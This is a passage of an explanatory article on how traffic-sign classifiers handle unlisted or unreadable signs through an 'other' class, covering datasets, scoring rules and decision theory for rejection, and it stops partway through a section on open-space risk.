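# The "Other Sign" Class in Traffic-Sign Recognition, and Whether Rejecting Unrecognised Signs Makes Driving Safer

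## How a car reads signs, and what "other sign" means

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying their type. Carmakers introduced it around 2008, in systems that read little more than round speed-limit signs and showed the limit on the dashboard. Research systems now identify dozens or hundreds of sign types, and some cars also use the result to adjust their speed or stop at stop signs.

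Each system has a taxonomy, a fixed list of the sign types it can recognise. Real roads also contain signs that are not on the list, listed signs made illegible by mud or distance, and posters or stickers that look like signs. Many systems have an extra label for these, usually "other sign" or "unknown". Rejection means not assigning a sign to any listed type, whether by using this label or by another method. Its effect on safety depends on the steps before it and on what the vehicle does afterwards, so it helps to follow one sign through the whole process.

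### From the camera to the vehicle

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete sign-recognition system that runs on a small computer on a car's dashboard and uses an ordinary webcam. Suppose the car approaches a 50 km/h sign.

A detector first draws a box around anything in the image that looks like a sign, without classifying it. The detector runs on every third frame, and a tracker estimates where the box has moved in between. The system drops very small boxes, because a distant sign covers too few pixels to read. It extends each remaining box by a fifth of its width on the left and right and a fifth of its height at the top and bottom, so that the crop includes the sign's edge and mounting. It then rescales the crop to a standard size.

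The classifier, a neural network trained on 41 categories from Indian roads, assigns the crop a probability for each category and picks the most probable. Blur or a passing vehicle can spoil any one frame, so the tracker links successive views of the same sign into a track, and the system keeps the five latest readings for each track. Once a label appears in at least three of the five, with high enough average confidence, the system locks it and ignores stray readings after that. At 71 km/h, the top speed in the road trial, the car covers about four metres between detections. A sign that stays in view for two or three seconds yields ten to fifteen readings, but a sign at a motorway exit may yield too few.

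Some systems then compare the reading with a map. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes an early prototype and explains why neither source is enough alone. Maps leave out temporary limits at roadworks and the changing limits on electronic signs, and a camera misses a sign behind a lorry. The two can also agree and be wrong. In one test case, the car had taken an exit with a limit of 50, but the camera read the 80 sign of the main road alongside. The map still placed the car on the main road and also gave 80, so no weighting of the two sources could have produced the right answer. The prototype got it right by detecting the lane change and accepting only decreases in the limit on an exit lane. When the last camera reading was too old and no nearby road had a different limit, it fell back on the map.

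The last step is to output the speed limit. Bargeton and colleagues intended it to be shown to the driver or used to set the cruise control's maximum speed.

### Why a closed-set classifier always gives a name

The final layer of most sign classifiers is a function called softmax. The network computes a raw score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A label's share is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that expression over all labels. The largest share is called the softmax confidence.

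Suppose a classifier has three labels: stop, give way and 50 km/h. In this invented example, a clear stop sign gets scores of 5, 2 and 1 for those labels, in that order. A no-entry sign, which fits none of them, gets −2, −5 and −6.

| Label | Score for the stop sign | Score for the no-entry sign | Share after softmax, both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | −2 | 93.6% |
| Give way | 2 | −5 | 4.7% |
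| 50 km/h | 1 | −6 | 1.7% |

The shares are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both columns. Softmax measures how much better one label fits than the others and discards information about how well any of them fits. Unfamiliar inputs often do get lower confidence in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Even if all three scores were equal, each label would get a third and the software would still have to pick one.

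A classifier of this kind is called closed-set because it must give every input one of its known labels. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a classifier trained on bicycles and airplanes. It learns a boundary between the two and labels everything on one side an airplane, however far it lies from any airplane in the training data. If a classifier measures confidence by distance from the boundary, the strangest inputs can get the most confident labels. Mishra and colleagues filmed one video in places with signs outside their 41 categories. The detector usually still found the sign, and the main failure was a confident wrong label.

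An open-set recognition system is meant to name known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes that were absent in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods for handling inputs unlike the training data, describes balancing these two aims as one of the field's main difficulties.

### Three kinds of input that end up as "other"

*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues) labels signs in street photographs from around the world and separates three cases that a single word like "other" would combine.

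An "other sign" may be a real sign that the taxonomy leaves out. Many countries have no complete public catalogue of their signs, and Ertler and colleagues put the number of possible types in the thousands. They chose 400 for their taxonomy and labelled the rest "other-sign". A longer list would help, but road law allows new signs to be added. Under the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, a state may design its own sign for any message that the treaty does not cover. In the United States, state and local agencies may put up new signs with their own wording, without a trial period. Drivers may well have to obey such a sign. A classifier that has no label for the sign cannot identify it even from a closer view, so the vehicle has to get the meaning from the sign's wording, its general type, a map or a person.

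**Some listed signs can't be read.** The annotators marked a sign as "ambiguous" when it was too small, too blurred or too heavily covered to classify. Such a sign has a correct label, but the image doesn't show enough to identify it. If the sign is too far away, the vehicle can wait for the next frames. If a branch or snow covers it, waiting helps little and a map is more useful. Mishra and colleagues also filmed a similar case, listed signs with unfamiliar shapes, materials or lettering. They expect more varied training data to help with those signs, but not with categories that are missing altogether.

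The annotators used "dummy" for objects that are not signs, such as car stickers and reflections. The Vienna Convention prohibits boards that road users might confuse with signs, but shop windows can still reflect real ones. The vehicle should ignore such objects and drive on.

No single response suits all three cases. If a car ignores everything labelled "other", it will ignore some genuine prohibitions, but braking every time would mean braking for stickers, which endangers traffic behind. Some systems still merge the cases. In the system of Mishra and colleagues, when the classifier labels a small detection as an advertisement, a further rule changes the label to "unknown", which the system treats as an uncertain reading.

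### What shape and colour still reveal

The outline and colours of an unlisted sign usually show its type. The Vienna Convention assigns characteristic shapes and colours to each class of sign. In its text as amended to 2006, most danger warnings are either upward-pointing triangles with a red border or yellow diamonds with a black border. Prohibitions are mostly circles with a wide red border. Instructions, such as a compulsory direction, are usually blue circles with white symbols. Stop and give-way signs have their own outlines, so that a driver can recognise them even when they are covered in snow or seen from behind.

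The United States has a different code, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for stop, the downward triangle for yield and the diamond for warnings. Rectangles are used for regulations, directions and some warnings, so colour has to distinguish them. Maryland MVA, the state's motor vehicle agency, teaches drivers that red means a prohibition such as stop or do not enter, yellow a general warning, and white a regulation such as a speed limit. A revision of the manual took effect in March 2026, but it made only minor technical and editorial changes, according to the Federal Register notice (2026).

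The most useful provision for rejection in the US manual requires signs that agencies word themselves to have the same shape and colour as standard signs of the same type. A classifier that cannot tell which sign a yellow diamond is could therefore still report a warning of some kind. The Vienna Convention gives human drivers something similar in sign A,32, "other dangers", which marks hazards that none of its specific warning signs covers. The sign keeps the shape of a warning sign, and drivers who see it know to take care.

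Shape and colour don't always show what kind of sign it is, and their meanings vary by country. A circular sign in Europe usually marks a prohibition or an instruction, while in the United States it warns of a railway crossing ahead. Even within the Vienna system, countries may show instructions as white circles with a red rim and black symbols, which look much like prohibitions. A system that falls back on shape and colour must therefore take the country into account.

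### Three ways to reject

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, groups designs by whether rejection happens inside the classifier, in a later step that depends on its output, or in a component separate from it. In sign recognition, these correspond respectively to a catch-all class, a confidence threshold and a separate monitor.

A catch-all class is an extra label that the network learns from examples, just as it learns the others. If we add "other" to the three-label classifier above and it scores 1 on the no-entry sign, it takes about 95% of the total, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. This works as long as new unknowns resemble the ones in training. Mahdavi and Carvalho consider it prohibitive to anticipate and train on every possible unknown, and that limit applies to a catch-all class too.

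A confidence threshold accepts the classifier's top label only if its confidence exceeds a set value, so it needs no examples of unknowns. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, used such a threshold and discarded every low-confidence crop as a false alarm by the detector. This assumes that confidence is low only when the crop doesn't show a sign, so if a muddy stop sign and a round sticker both get low confidence, both are discarded as "not a sign".

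Thresholds also fail when the network is confident but wrong. In the table above, a threshold of 90% would have accepted the no-entry sign as a stop sign. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that a range of threshold methods accepted unknowns that resemble a known class, because the network gave them high confidence. A stronger encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, sometimes made this worse. They tested images of birds, aircraft and other objects, not road signs, but road signs could easily have the same problem. Designers make signs in families, so a speed limit of 45 looks much like a 40 or a 50. Raising the threshold catches more of these unknowns but also rejects more known signs that look slightly unusual.

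A separate monitor checks only whether the input resembles the training data, while the classifier names the sign. The monitor can examine the image itself or the classifier's internal activity. One method in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses the activation pattern just before the network's final layer to estimate how likely the input is to be unknown. A monitor can also use information that softmax discards, such as the difference between the raw scores of 5 and −2 in the example, where the confidences are the same.

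The rejection method should depend on why the classifier is unsure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where an input could belong to either of two known classes, from novelty rejection, where it is too different from anything in training. A blurred sign that could read 50 or 60 calls for ambiguity rejection, while a sign outside the known classes calls for novelty rejection. Mahdavi and Carvalho warn that a rule designed for ambiguity does not protect against unknown inputs, because these may lie far from every decision boundary and so be classified with high confidence.

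### Driver assistance and driverless operation

With driver assistance, a person reads the sign too. If the system rejects a speed-limit sign and leaves the display blank, an attentive driver loses very little, and a blank may well be better than a wrong number. Cruise control that takes its maximum speed from signs is a harder case, because the car may already have begun to speed up or slow down by the time the driver corrects it.

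Mishra and colleagues point out that errors matter most directly in driverless operation, where no human can correct a misread limit, and that a label which flickers between two values gives the planning software conflicting constraints. When the car rejects a sign, it must still act. Its default action may be to ignore the sign, slow down or rely on a map. Keeping to the old speed past an unread 30 sign is also a decision, whether or not an engineer made it deliberately.

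Suppose a closed-set classifier labels an unlisted "road closed" sign as a 50 km/h limit, and its developers fix the mistake by adding a catch-all class. The classifier now makes one fewer error on the test. If the car ignores rejected signs by default, it still drives towards the closure. If it brakes by default, it stops in time, but it may also brake for a sticker on a van. Counting classifier errors therefore doesn't show which car is safer. That requires evidence on whether the whole vehicle, with its default action and with or without a driver, gets into less danger when it rejects signs than when it guesses.

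## What datasets put in the catch-all class and how they score it

A classifier learns what "other" means from the pictures with that label, and most researchers take those pictures from public datasets. In the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, about two-thirds of all signs are labelled "other-sign". The best-known German benchmark has no such label. In a large Chinese dataset, the "other" labels are for objects that only look like traffic signs. The datasets also differ in their scoring rules, and under some of them a mistake about the class may not lower the score.

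### How annotators matched signs to templates

Mapillary is an online platform where people share street-level photographs. Ertler and colleagues chose about 52,000 of them from around the world. Trained annotators drew 257,541 boxes, one around every traffic sign whose shorter side was longer than 10 pixels. They included direction, information and highway signs, whereas earlier datasets had covered only particular types.

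To name the sign in each box, the team collected thousands of templates, which are clean pictures of signs, from Wikimedia Commons and grouped them by appearance and meaning. An annotator then picked the template that matched each sign. There were too many templates to look through every time, so a small neural network sorted them by similarity to the photograph.

The network turns each image into a vector of 128 numbers. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In training, a pair from the same template group gets a penalty of 1 − s. A pair from different groups gets a penalty of s − 0.2, or zero if s is below 0.2. For example, two stop-sign images with a similarity of 0.9 get a penalty of 0.1, while a stop sign and a no-entry sign with a similarity of 0.6 get a penalty of 0.4. Training reduces these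 penalties by making the vectors more similar for images from the same group and less similar for images from different groups. The team made the training images by pasting distorted templates onto random backgrounds, so this step needed no labelled photographs.

Annotators could also search the templates by text, and the team could add a missing template without retraining the network. *Supplementary Material for The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset*, by Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, reports that annotators took an average of 19.6 seconds per sign.

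After the annotators had chosen their templates, the team inspected the templates in use, selected some of them and grouped those into classes that nobody should confuse. A clear sign can therefore be an "other-sign" because the team did not select its template. Ertler and colleagues described 313 classes in 2019 and 400 in 2020, so some signs in the same photographs gained a name. The 87 extra classes reduced the catch-all by only about 5,400 signs, or 3%, because most of the added types are rare. Mapillary offers 1,500 sign classes on its own platform, so many signs outside the 400 have names there.

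Mapillary puts templates with the same meaning in separate classes if they look clearly different. In the class name "warning--crossroads--g2", for example, the three parts give the family, the sign and the appearance group. A crossroads warning in a design outside the selected groups would be labelled "other-sign", which would no longer record that it is a warning.

A second annotator checked 5,000 images containing 26,000 signs. Of the boxes, 0.5% needed correction and 2.45% were false positives, and the first pass had missed 0.89% of the signs. These figures measure errors in the boxes, which were drawn before anyone classified the signs. Ertler and colleagues do not report how often two annotators would choose the same template or agree that a sign is unreadable, so it is unknown how often signs were wrongly put in the catch-all class or left out of it.

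### What the remainder contains

In the 2020 version, 88,094 boxes belong to one of the 400 classes, and the other 169,447 (66%) belong to none of them. Ertler and colleagues list what these remaining boxes contain but give no counts. Counts exist for the 2019 version, which had almost exactly the same boxes but 313 classes.

| Part of the 2019 remainder | Boxes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous signs | 85,122 | 48.7% |
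| Signs for which annotators selected no template | 23,468 | 13.4% |
| Direction signs | 23,407 | 13.4% |
| Signs with a template outside the 313 classes | 21,897 | 12.5% |
| Information signs | 9,141 | 5.2% |
| Exterior signs, which contain other signs | 6,451 | 3.7% |
| Highway shields (route-number signs) | 3,416 | 2.0% |
| Barrier signs | 1,917 | 1.1% |

The annotators could not read nearly half of the signs in the remainder. Many of these may well be ordinary stop signs or speed limit signs that were too far from the camera. Signs with no template or with a template outside the list best fit the everyday idea of an unlisted sign, and together they make up 26%.

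The annotations have attributes, separate from the class label, for signs that are "ambiguous", partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, and for "dummies", the stickers and reflections that only look like signs. A developer could use these attributes to train one label for unreadable signs and another for unlisted ones. The breakdown does not list dummies separately, so it is unclear how many there are.

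### The 401-way classifier and its training batches

Ertler and colleagues first tried using a single network to find and classify signs, but it performed badly in early trials. They suspected that small signs lost too much detail, and that each training batch contained too few classes because most signs were "other-sign". They therefore trained the detector and a small classifier separately.

The classifier receives a crop of 40 by 40 pixels. Seven convolution layers, which look for local patterns such as edges and strokes, feed a layer of 256 features, which leads to two outputs. One is a softmax over 401 labels, made up of 400 named classes and "other-sign" for signs outside them. The other is a single number that separates signs from background, since the detector can box things that are not signs. The system can therefore decline to name a crop by classifying it as either background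 or "other-sign".

For each training batch of 500 crops, Ertler and colleagues drew 100 classes at random, took four crops from each, and added 100 background crops. They do not specify whether "other-sign" was drawn on the same terms as the named classes. If it was, it appeared in about a quarter of the batches, with four crops each time, and so made up one crop in 500 on average, although it accounts for two signs in three on the road.

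Balanced batches help with rare signs, but they also affect how readily the classifier rejects. Suppose a blurred crop looks twice as typical of a stop sign as of the catch-all. If both labels are equally common, the probability of a stop sign is 2 in 3, or 67%. If the street has 20 unlisted or unreadable signs for every stop sign, the probability is 2 in 22, or 9%. A classifier trained on balanced batches gives a probability close to 67%, so it will tend to label too many crops as specific signs unless its developers correct the scores for how common each label is on the street.

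### Why 81.8 does not measure the catch-all

The main result is a mean average precision of 81.8. To calculate average precision for one class, the evaluator sorts all detections with that label by confidence and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's real signs found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean is taken over the 400 named classes, with equal weight for each class however rare it is.

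Before this calculation, the evaluator matches each detected box to an annotated box if their shared area is more than half of their combined area, whatever the labels. It then removes all annotations and detections of the catch-all class, "other-sign", because, as Ertler and colleagues put it, "we do not want to evaluate on this general class".

| Sign in the photograph | Label from the classifier | Effect on the score |
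|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Stop | Correct detection |
| Stop sign | Other-sign | Missed stop sign, so recall for "stop" falls |
| Unlisted sign | Other-sign | None, because both boxes disappear |
| Unlisted sign | Stop | Either a false stop sign or no effect |

In the second row, the evaluator discards the rejection but still counts the real stop sign, so the score falls. Calling the stop sign "give way" would be worse, since the evaluator would record both a missed stop sign and a false give-way sign.

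The last row is the dangerous error, and the published description doesn't make clear how it is scored. If the rule is applied literally, the evaluator removes the unlisted sign's annotation, which leaves the "stop" detection without a match, so it counts as a false stop sign. But the evaluator has already matched the two boxes and may discard the detection along with the annotation, in which case the error is not penalised.

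In an invented example, a street has ten stop signs and 20 unlisted signs. The classifier names eight of the stop signs correctly and rejects two. It rejects 15 of the unlisted signs and calls five of them "stop". If the evaluator discards those five, every remaining "stop" detection is correct and average precision is 80%. If the evaluator counts them as errors, only eight of the 13 "stop" detections are correct, but average precision depends on how the detections rank by confidence. It stays at 80% if all five errors rank below the correct detections, because an error lowers average precision only when it ranks above a correct detection. If all five rank above the correct detections, it falls to about 35%.

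The 15 correct rejections add nothing to the score under either rule. Under the lenient rule, a classifier that never used "other-sign" would lose no points and might gain some by naming the two rejected stop signs. Ertler and colleagues also tested whether extra, automatically labelled crops improve the classifier. That test used about 17,600 test-set crops, which matches the number of test signs in the named classes, so it also appears to leave out the catch-all. Unlisted signs do count in the separate test of the detector, which scored 88.4, but that test measures how well it finds signs of any kind, not whether unlisted signs are rejected.

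Scoring the class properly would require both the share of listed signs that the classifier wrongly rejects and the share of unlisted signs that it wrongly names. Ertler and colleagues report neither, so anyone who wants to know how well "other-sign" works has to run the classifier on the validation set, whose annotations are public, and count both kinds of error.

### Datasets with no catch-all

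The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has 43 classes and 39,210 labelled crops in its public part. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) explains that the benchmark is easier than real driving because the sign fills most of each picture, the classifier only has to decide which type it is, and there are no negative samples, meaning pictures of anything else. The best classifiers had already reached 99.67% on it, but that figure doesn't measure how they handle signs outside the 43 classes.

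Other datasets also have few classes. The overview by Ertler and colleagues lists 20 for the Swedish Traffic Signs dataset and 47 for the American LISA dataset. When annotators draw boxes only around the signs on a dataset's list, the other signs in the photograph have no label. A detector trained on these pictures learns to treat those signs as background, which becomes an unintended catch-all class.

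An experiment by Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images*, suggests that leaving signs unlabelled in training images harms detection. They trained a detector without any real street scenes, by pasting sign templates onto ordinary photographs. They removed traffic scenes from the collection because unlabelled signs in the photographs teach the detector to overlook signs. On German test images, the detector reached a mean average precision of 91.75%, compared with 87.01% when they left the traffic scenes in. The drop probably came from the unlabelled signs rather than the street scenery, because on Chinese test images, backgrounds from real streets known to contain no signs improved the result by about two points.

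A dataset can also mark some objects to be ignored. ViCoS, a computer-vision laboratory in Ljubljana, offers a version of its DFG traffic-sign dataset that marks training signs smaller than 30 pixels as "ignore". Training code usually skips these signs, so the network learns neither to name them nor to treat them as background. This suits unreadable signs, but it does not train the classifier to reject them.

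### The "other" labels in Tsinghua-Tencent

Zhu and colleagues built the Tsinghua-Tencent dataset from Chinese street panoramas. It has 100,000 images, of which 10,000 contain about 30,000 signs in total. They sorted the signs into warnings, prohibitions and mandatory signs, whose labels begin with "w", "p" and "i" respectively. Each category has its own catch-all class, labelled "wo", "po" or "io".

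Zhu and colleagues describe the contents of the three catch-all labels as signs that resemble traffic signs "but are in fact not", although the labels' names suggest unlisted warnings, prohibitions and instructions. Tabelini and colleagues later removed all three labels, which left 42 classes. They described them as groups "that are not traffic signs, thus irrelevant", which matches the original definition.

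The labels may not be irrelevant, since "po" could keep a car from braking for a round red advertisement. The objects are still on the street even if a dataset drops their label. Tabelini and colleagues found that some of their detector's false alarms were real signs of other kinds, including signs that were not traffic signs.

The three labels count in the original results, unlike Mapillary's catch-all. Zhu and colleagues trained on the 45 classes with at least 100 examples, which included all three, and reported recall and accuracy for each class. Their "accuracy" is in effect precision, the share of detections with a given label that are correct.

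| Label | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "io" (resembles a mandatory sign) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| "po" (resembles a prohibition) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| "wo" (resembles a warning) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| All signs | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The network missed more than half of the objects labelled "wo", and about half of its "wo" detections were wrong. Its recall and precision for "wo" are the lowest of any class. Recall for "io" is close to the overall figure, though, so a catch-all isn't always hard to learn. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the gap. The objects under "io" may look more alike, or the gap may come from how the researchers added training pictures. For classes with fewer than 1,000 examples, they pasted copies of the official template into street scenes, but a class of objects that are not traffic signs has no official template.

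The dataset also tests whether a detector can reject plain background. Zhu and colleagues ran their detector on the 90,000 images without signs, and it raised no false alarms. Lookalikes are harder to reject, as the figures for "wo" show.

Zhu and colleagues also offer annotations from 2021 "with more classification", which have 232 classes according to Dataset Ninja's *Tsinghua Tencent 2021 Dataset*. Results for the "other" labels in the 2016 annotations may therefore not apply to the 2021 ones.

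### Coarse labels in Mapillary Vistas

Mapillary Vistas, an older street-scene dataset from the same platform, labels everything in a picture, from road surface to sky, but for signs it records only whether the camera sees the front or the back. A network trained on these labels can find signs but cannot tell a stop sign from a parking sign.

In *Mapillary Vistas Validation for Fine-Grained Traffic Signs*, Garg and Aich (2025) had experts relabel the signs in 2,000 Mapillary Vistas images using ten named types, including stop, yield, speed limit, do not enter and turn restriction, plus "others". Because the list is so short, "others" has to cover the warnings for bends, roadworks and railway crossings. Garg and Aich count "others" as one of the 11 possible answers when they test a model, so a model earns credit for choosing it correctly.

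The datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Named sign types | What the catch-all contains | Trained? | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | 400 | Unreadable, unlisted, direction and information signs | Yes, as one label of 401 | No, removed before scoring |
| German recognition benchmark | 43 | No catch-all | No | No |
| Tsinghua-Tencent, Zhu and colleagues | 42 | Objects that resemble warnings, prohibitions or mandatory signs | Yes, as three labels | Yes, each separately |
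| Tsinghua-Tencent, Tabelini and colleagues | 42 | No catch-all, since they removed the three labels | No | No |
| Mapillary Vistas, original labels | None | No catch-all, only front or back | No | No |
| Mapillary Vistas, Garg and Aich | 10 | All signs outside the ten types | No, the images are for testing | Yes, as one answer of 11 |

Datasets define "other" differently, so the definition needs to be checked before a label from one dataset is used with another. A sign labelled "other-sign" in Mapillary may be a prohibition that the driver has to obey, while a sign labelled "po" in Tsinghua-Tencent is one the driver should ignore.

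### What a model can learn from leftovers

Pictures of stop signs share an octagon, a colour and usually a word, which a network can learn to recognise. The pictures in "other-sign" share only their absence from the list of named classes, so the network learns the features of the largest groups among them. In Mapillary, these are blur and small size, followed by the large text panels typical of direction signs. A sharp picture of a round red sign absent from the training data has none of these features and looks much more like one of the named prohibition signs.

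A classifier could reject every ambiguous, direction, information, exterior, highway and barrier sign, but give a false name to every sign that has no template or one outside the list. By the 2019 counts, it would still reject 74% of the catch-all. If the benchmark scored "other-sign" with a single figure, that classifier would look fairly good, although it would fail on every sign of the most important kind. A useful test would have to report unlisted signs separately from unreadable ones, which Mapillary's attributes make possible. It should also include types of sign that were absent from training, as in the open-set experiments that researchers have since built on Mapillary's classes.

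None of these researchers present the catch-all as a safety feature. Mapillary announced its dataset in 2019 as a contribution to traffic safety and self-driving, but didn't mention "other-sign" in the announcement. Ertler and colleagues hope to extend their taxonomy to all the world's signs, which would leave few signs in the catch-all. Garg and Aich cite safety as a reason for more specific names, arguing that a vehicle can't choose a manoeuvre until it knows which sign it faces. Zhu and colleagues come closest, because they included images without signs to test whether a detector can distinguish real signs from similar objects. But they treat this as a test of recognition and don't discuss what a car should do when it meets an object labelled "other".

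## The theory of when declining to name a sign reduces risk

Declining to name a sign reduces risk when the vehicle's default action is expected to cause less harm than acting on the classifier's best guess. Comparing them requires the probability of each possible sign and the harm each action would cause if that sign were present. The classical theory, from 1970, treats every rejection as equally harmful, but on a road the harm varies. The probabilities are also least reliable for signs outside the taxonomy.

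### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's rule covers the simplest case, in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, whatever the sign is. If the most probable label has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. The classifier should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than d, which is when p is below 1 − d.

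If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If a crop has a 70% probability of being a 50 km/h sign, naming it has an expected penalty of 0.3, so rejecting it for a penalty of 0.2 is better. The classifier doesn't need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision here, because both are above 0.8.

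Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for when some errors are worse than others. For each label, the classifier multiplies the loss from using that label on each possible true sign by the probability of that sign, then adds the results. It picks the label with the lowest total and rejects the input if even that total exceeds the loss from rejecting. The designer can therefore assign a far smaller loss to reading a 50 sign as a 60 than to reading a stop sign as a parking sign.

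### When the cost of rejecting depends on the sign

The cost of rejection can vary too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), where x is the input. For a vehicle, this cost is the cost of the default action, and it depends on the true sign, which the vehicle doesn't know. The vehicle therefore has to average over the possibilities:

Expected cost of an action = sum over all possible signs of (probability of the sign × cost of the action if that sign is there)

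Suppose a crop has a 10% probability of showing a stop sign and a 90% probability of showing something irrelevant, such as an advertisement. The loss values below are invented.

| Action | Cost if it is a stop sign | Cost if it is irrelevant | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow down | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss, at 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Ignoring the crop has an expected loss about seven times as high, even though "other" is nine times as probable as "stop". Chow's rule with d at 0.2 would accept "other", because its probability of 90% is above the 80% threshold.

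The best action depends on the probability q that the sign is a stop sign. The expected loss is 100q for ignoring the sign, 5q + (1 − q) for slowing, and 3(1 − q) for stopping. Ignoring is therefore best when q is below 1/96 (about 1%), slowing is best between 1/96 and 2/7 (about 29%), and stopping is best above 2/7. Between 29% and 50%, the vehicle should stop even though "other" is still the most likely label.

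These limits depend on the traffic. If a lorry is close behind, needless braking might be four times as harmful, which raises the harm to 4 for slowing and 12 for stopping. The vehicle should then ignore the crop when q is below 4/99, or about 4%.

A badly chosen default action can make rejection worse than guessing. Suppose the stop-sign probability is 60%, the threshold is 80%, and the vehicle ignores whatever the classifier rejects. Rejecting the sign then has an expected loss of 60. A closed-set classifier would have labelled it "stop", and stopping has an expected loss of only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

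The planning software also loses information if it receives only the label "other". For example, 100 crops might receive this label, of which 80 are certainly irrelevant and 20 each have a 10% chance of being a stop sign. Ignoring them all has an expected loss of 200, and slowing for them all has an expected loss of 108. If the classifier passes on its probabilities, the vehicle can ignore the 80 and slow for the 20, which reduces the expected loss to 28.

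The system can also wait for a better view, which does little harm while the sign is far away. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, argue that an occasional rejection is usually acceptable in traffic-sign recognition, provided that the correct reading comes early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer. For a pedestrian detector, they expect a rejection to trigger emergency braking. They also note that some systems, such as those in aircraft, have no safe way to stop. A later paper by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), also titled *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describes rejection as transferring responsibility from the classifier to the rest of the system, which might check GPS data or ask the driver to take over. By the cost calculation, this transfer is worthwhile only if the rest of the system can respond well enough.

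### Coverage and the error rate among accepted answers

Researchers usually judge a rejector without modelling the vehicle. They measure coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier names, and the selective error rate, which is the share of those named inputs it gets wrong. Franc and colleagues use the broader term selective risk, which is the average loss on the named inputs and equals the selective error rate when every error has a loss of 1.

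Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 crops right. A rejector then removes 150 of the answers, 80 of them wrong and 70 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Rejected | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 85%, and the selective error rate is 20 out of 850, or 2.4%, compared with 10% without rejection. Zoppi and colleagues also recommend measuring the share of rejections that removed an error, here 53%, and the share of errors removed, here 80%. They stress that a rejector never increases the number of correct answers. In this example it lowers the number from 900 to 830.

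Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective error. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common practice of plotting the error rate against the rejection rate to show this trade-off. A designer can assign a loss to each rejection, cap the selective error rate and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective error. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds a limit, and that only the limit differs. A team that sets a target of 95% coverage has therefore also assigned a loss to rejection, perhaps without noticing.

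Neither number measures what happens after a rejection. Under Franc and colleagues' definition, the classifier's answers on rejected inputs have no effect on selective risk. The selective error rate in the example would still be 2.4% if the 70 correct answers lost were all for stop signs and the car ignored them, if they were for parking signs, or if the car slowed down each time.

### Wrong probabilities and missing labels

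Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice. Small errors in the probabilities matter most when one outcome is very harmful. If the true probability of a stop sign is 2% but the network gives 0.5%, the vehicle will ignore the crop, with an expected loss of 2, although slowing would have had an expected loss of about 1.1. The outputs of a network trained on balanced batches, like Mapillary's, need correcting before they can be used in such a calculation.

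*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would suit road signs, since a network may be overconfident about speed limits and underconfident about stop signs. Franc and colleagues showed that the best rejection rule for a given classifier can be built without accurate probabilities, using only a score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true expected loss. They give two methods for learning such a score from examples.

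A closed-set classifier has a further problem. Its probabilities add up to one over the known labels, so they assume that the sign is one of those labels. Suppose the network gives a crop 97% for "stop", but 20% of the crops that look like this on real roads are unlisted signs. Even if the 97% is right for listed signs, the overall probability of a stop sign is only 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%. With a threshold of 80%, Chow's rule would accept the crop at 97% but reject it at 78%. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) separates classification with a reject option from open-set recognition because classification with a reject option assumes that every test input belongs to a known class.

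### Open-space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem. They treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Open space is the part of it far from any training example, where the classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label. Open-space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies there:

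Open-space risk = volume of open space labelled as the class ÷ total volume labelled as the class

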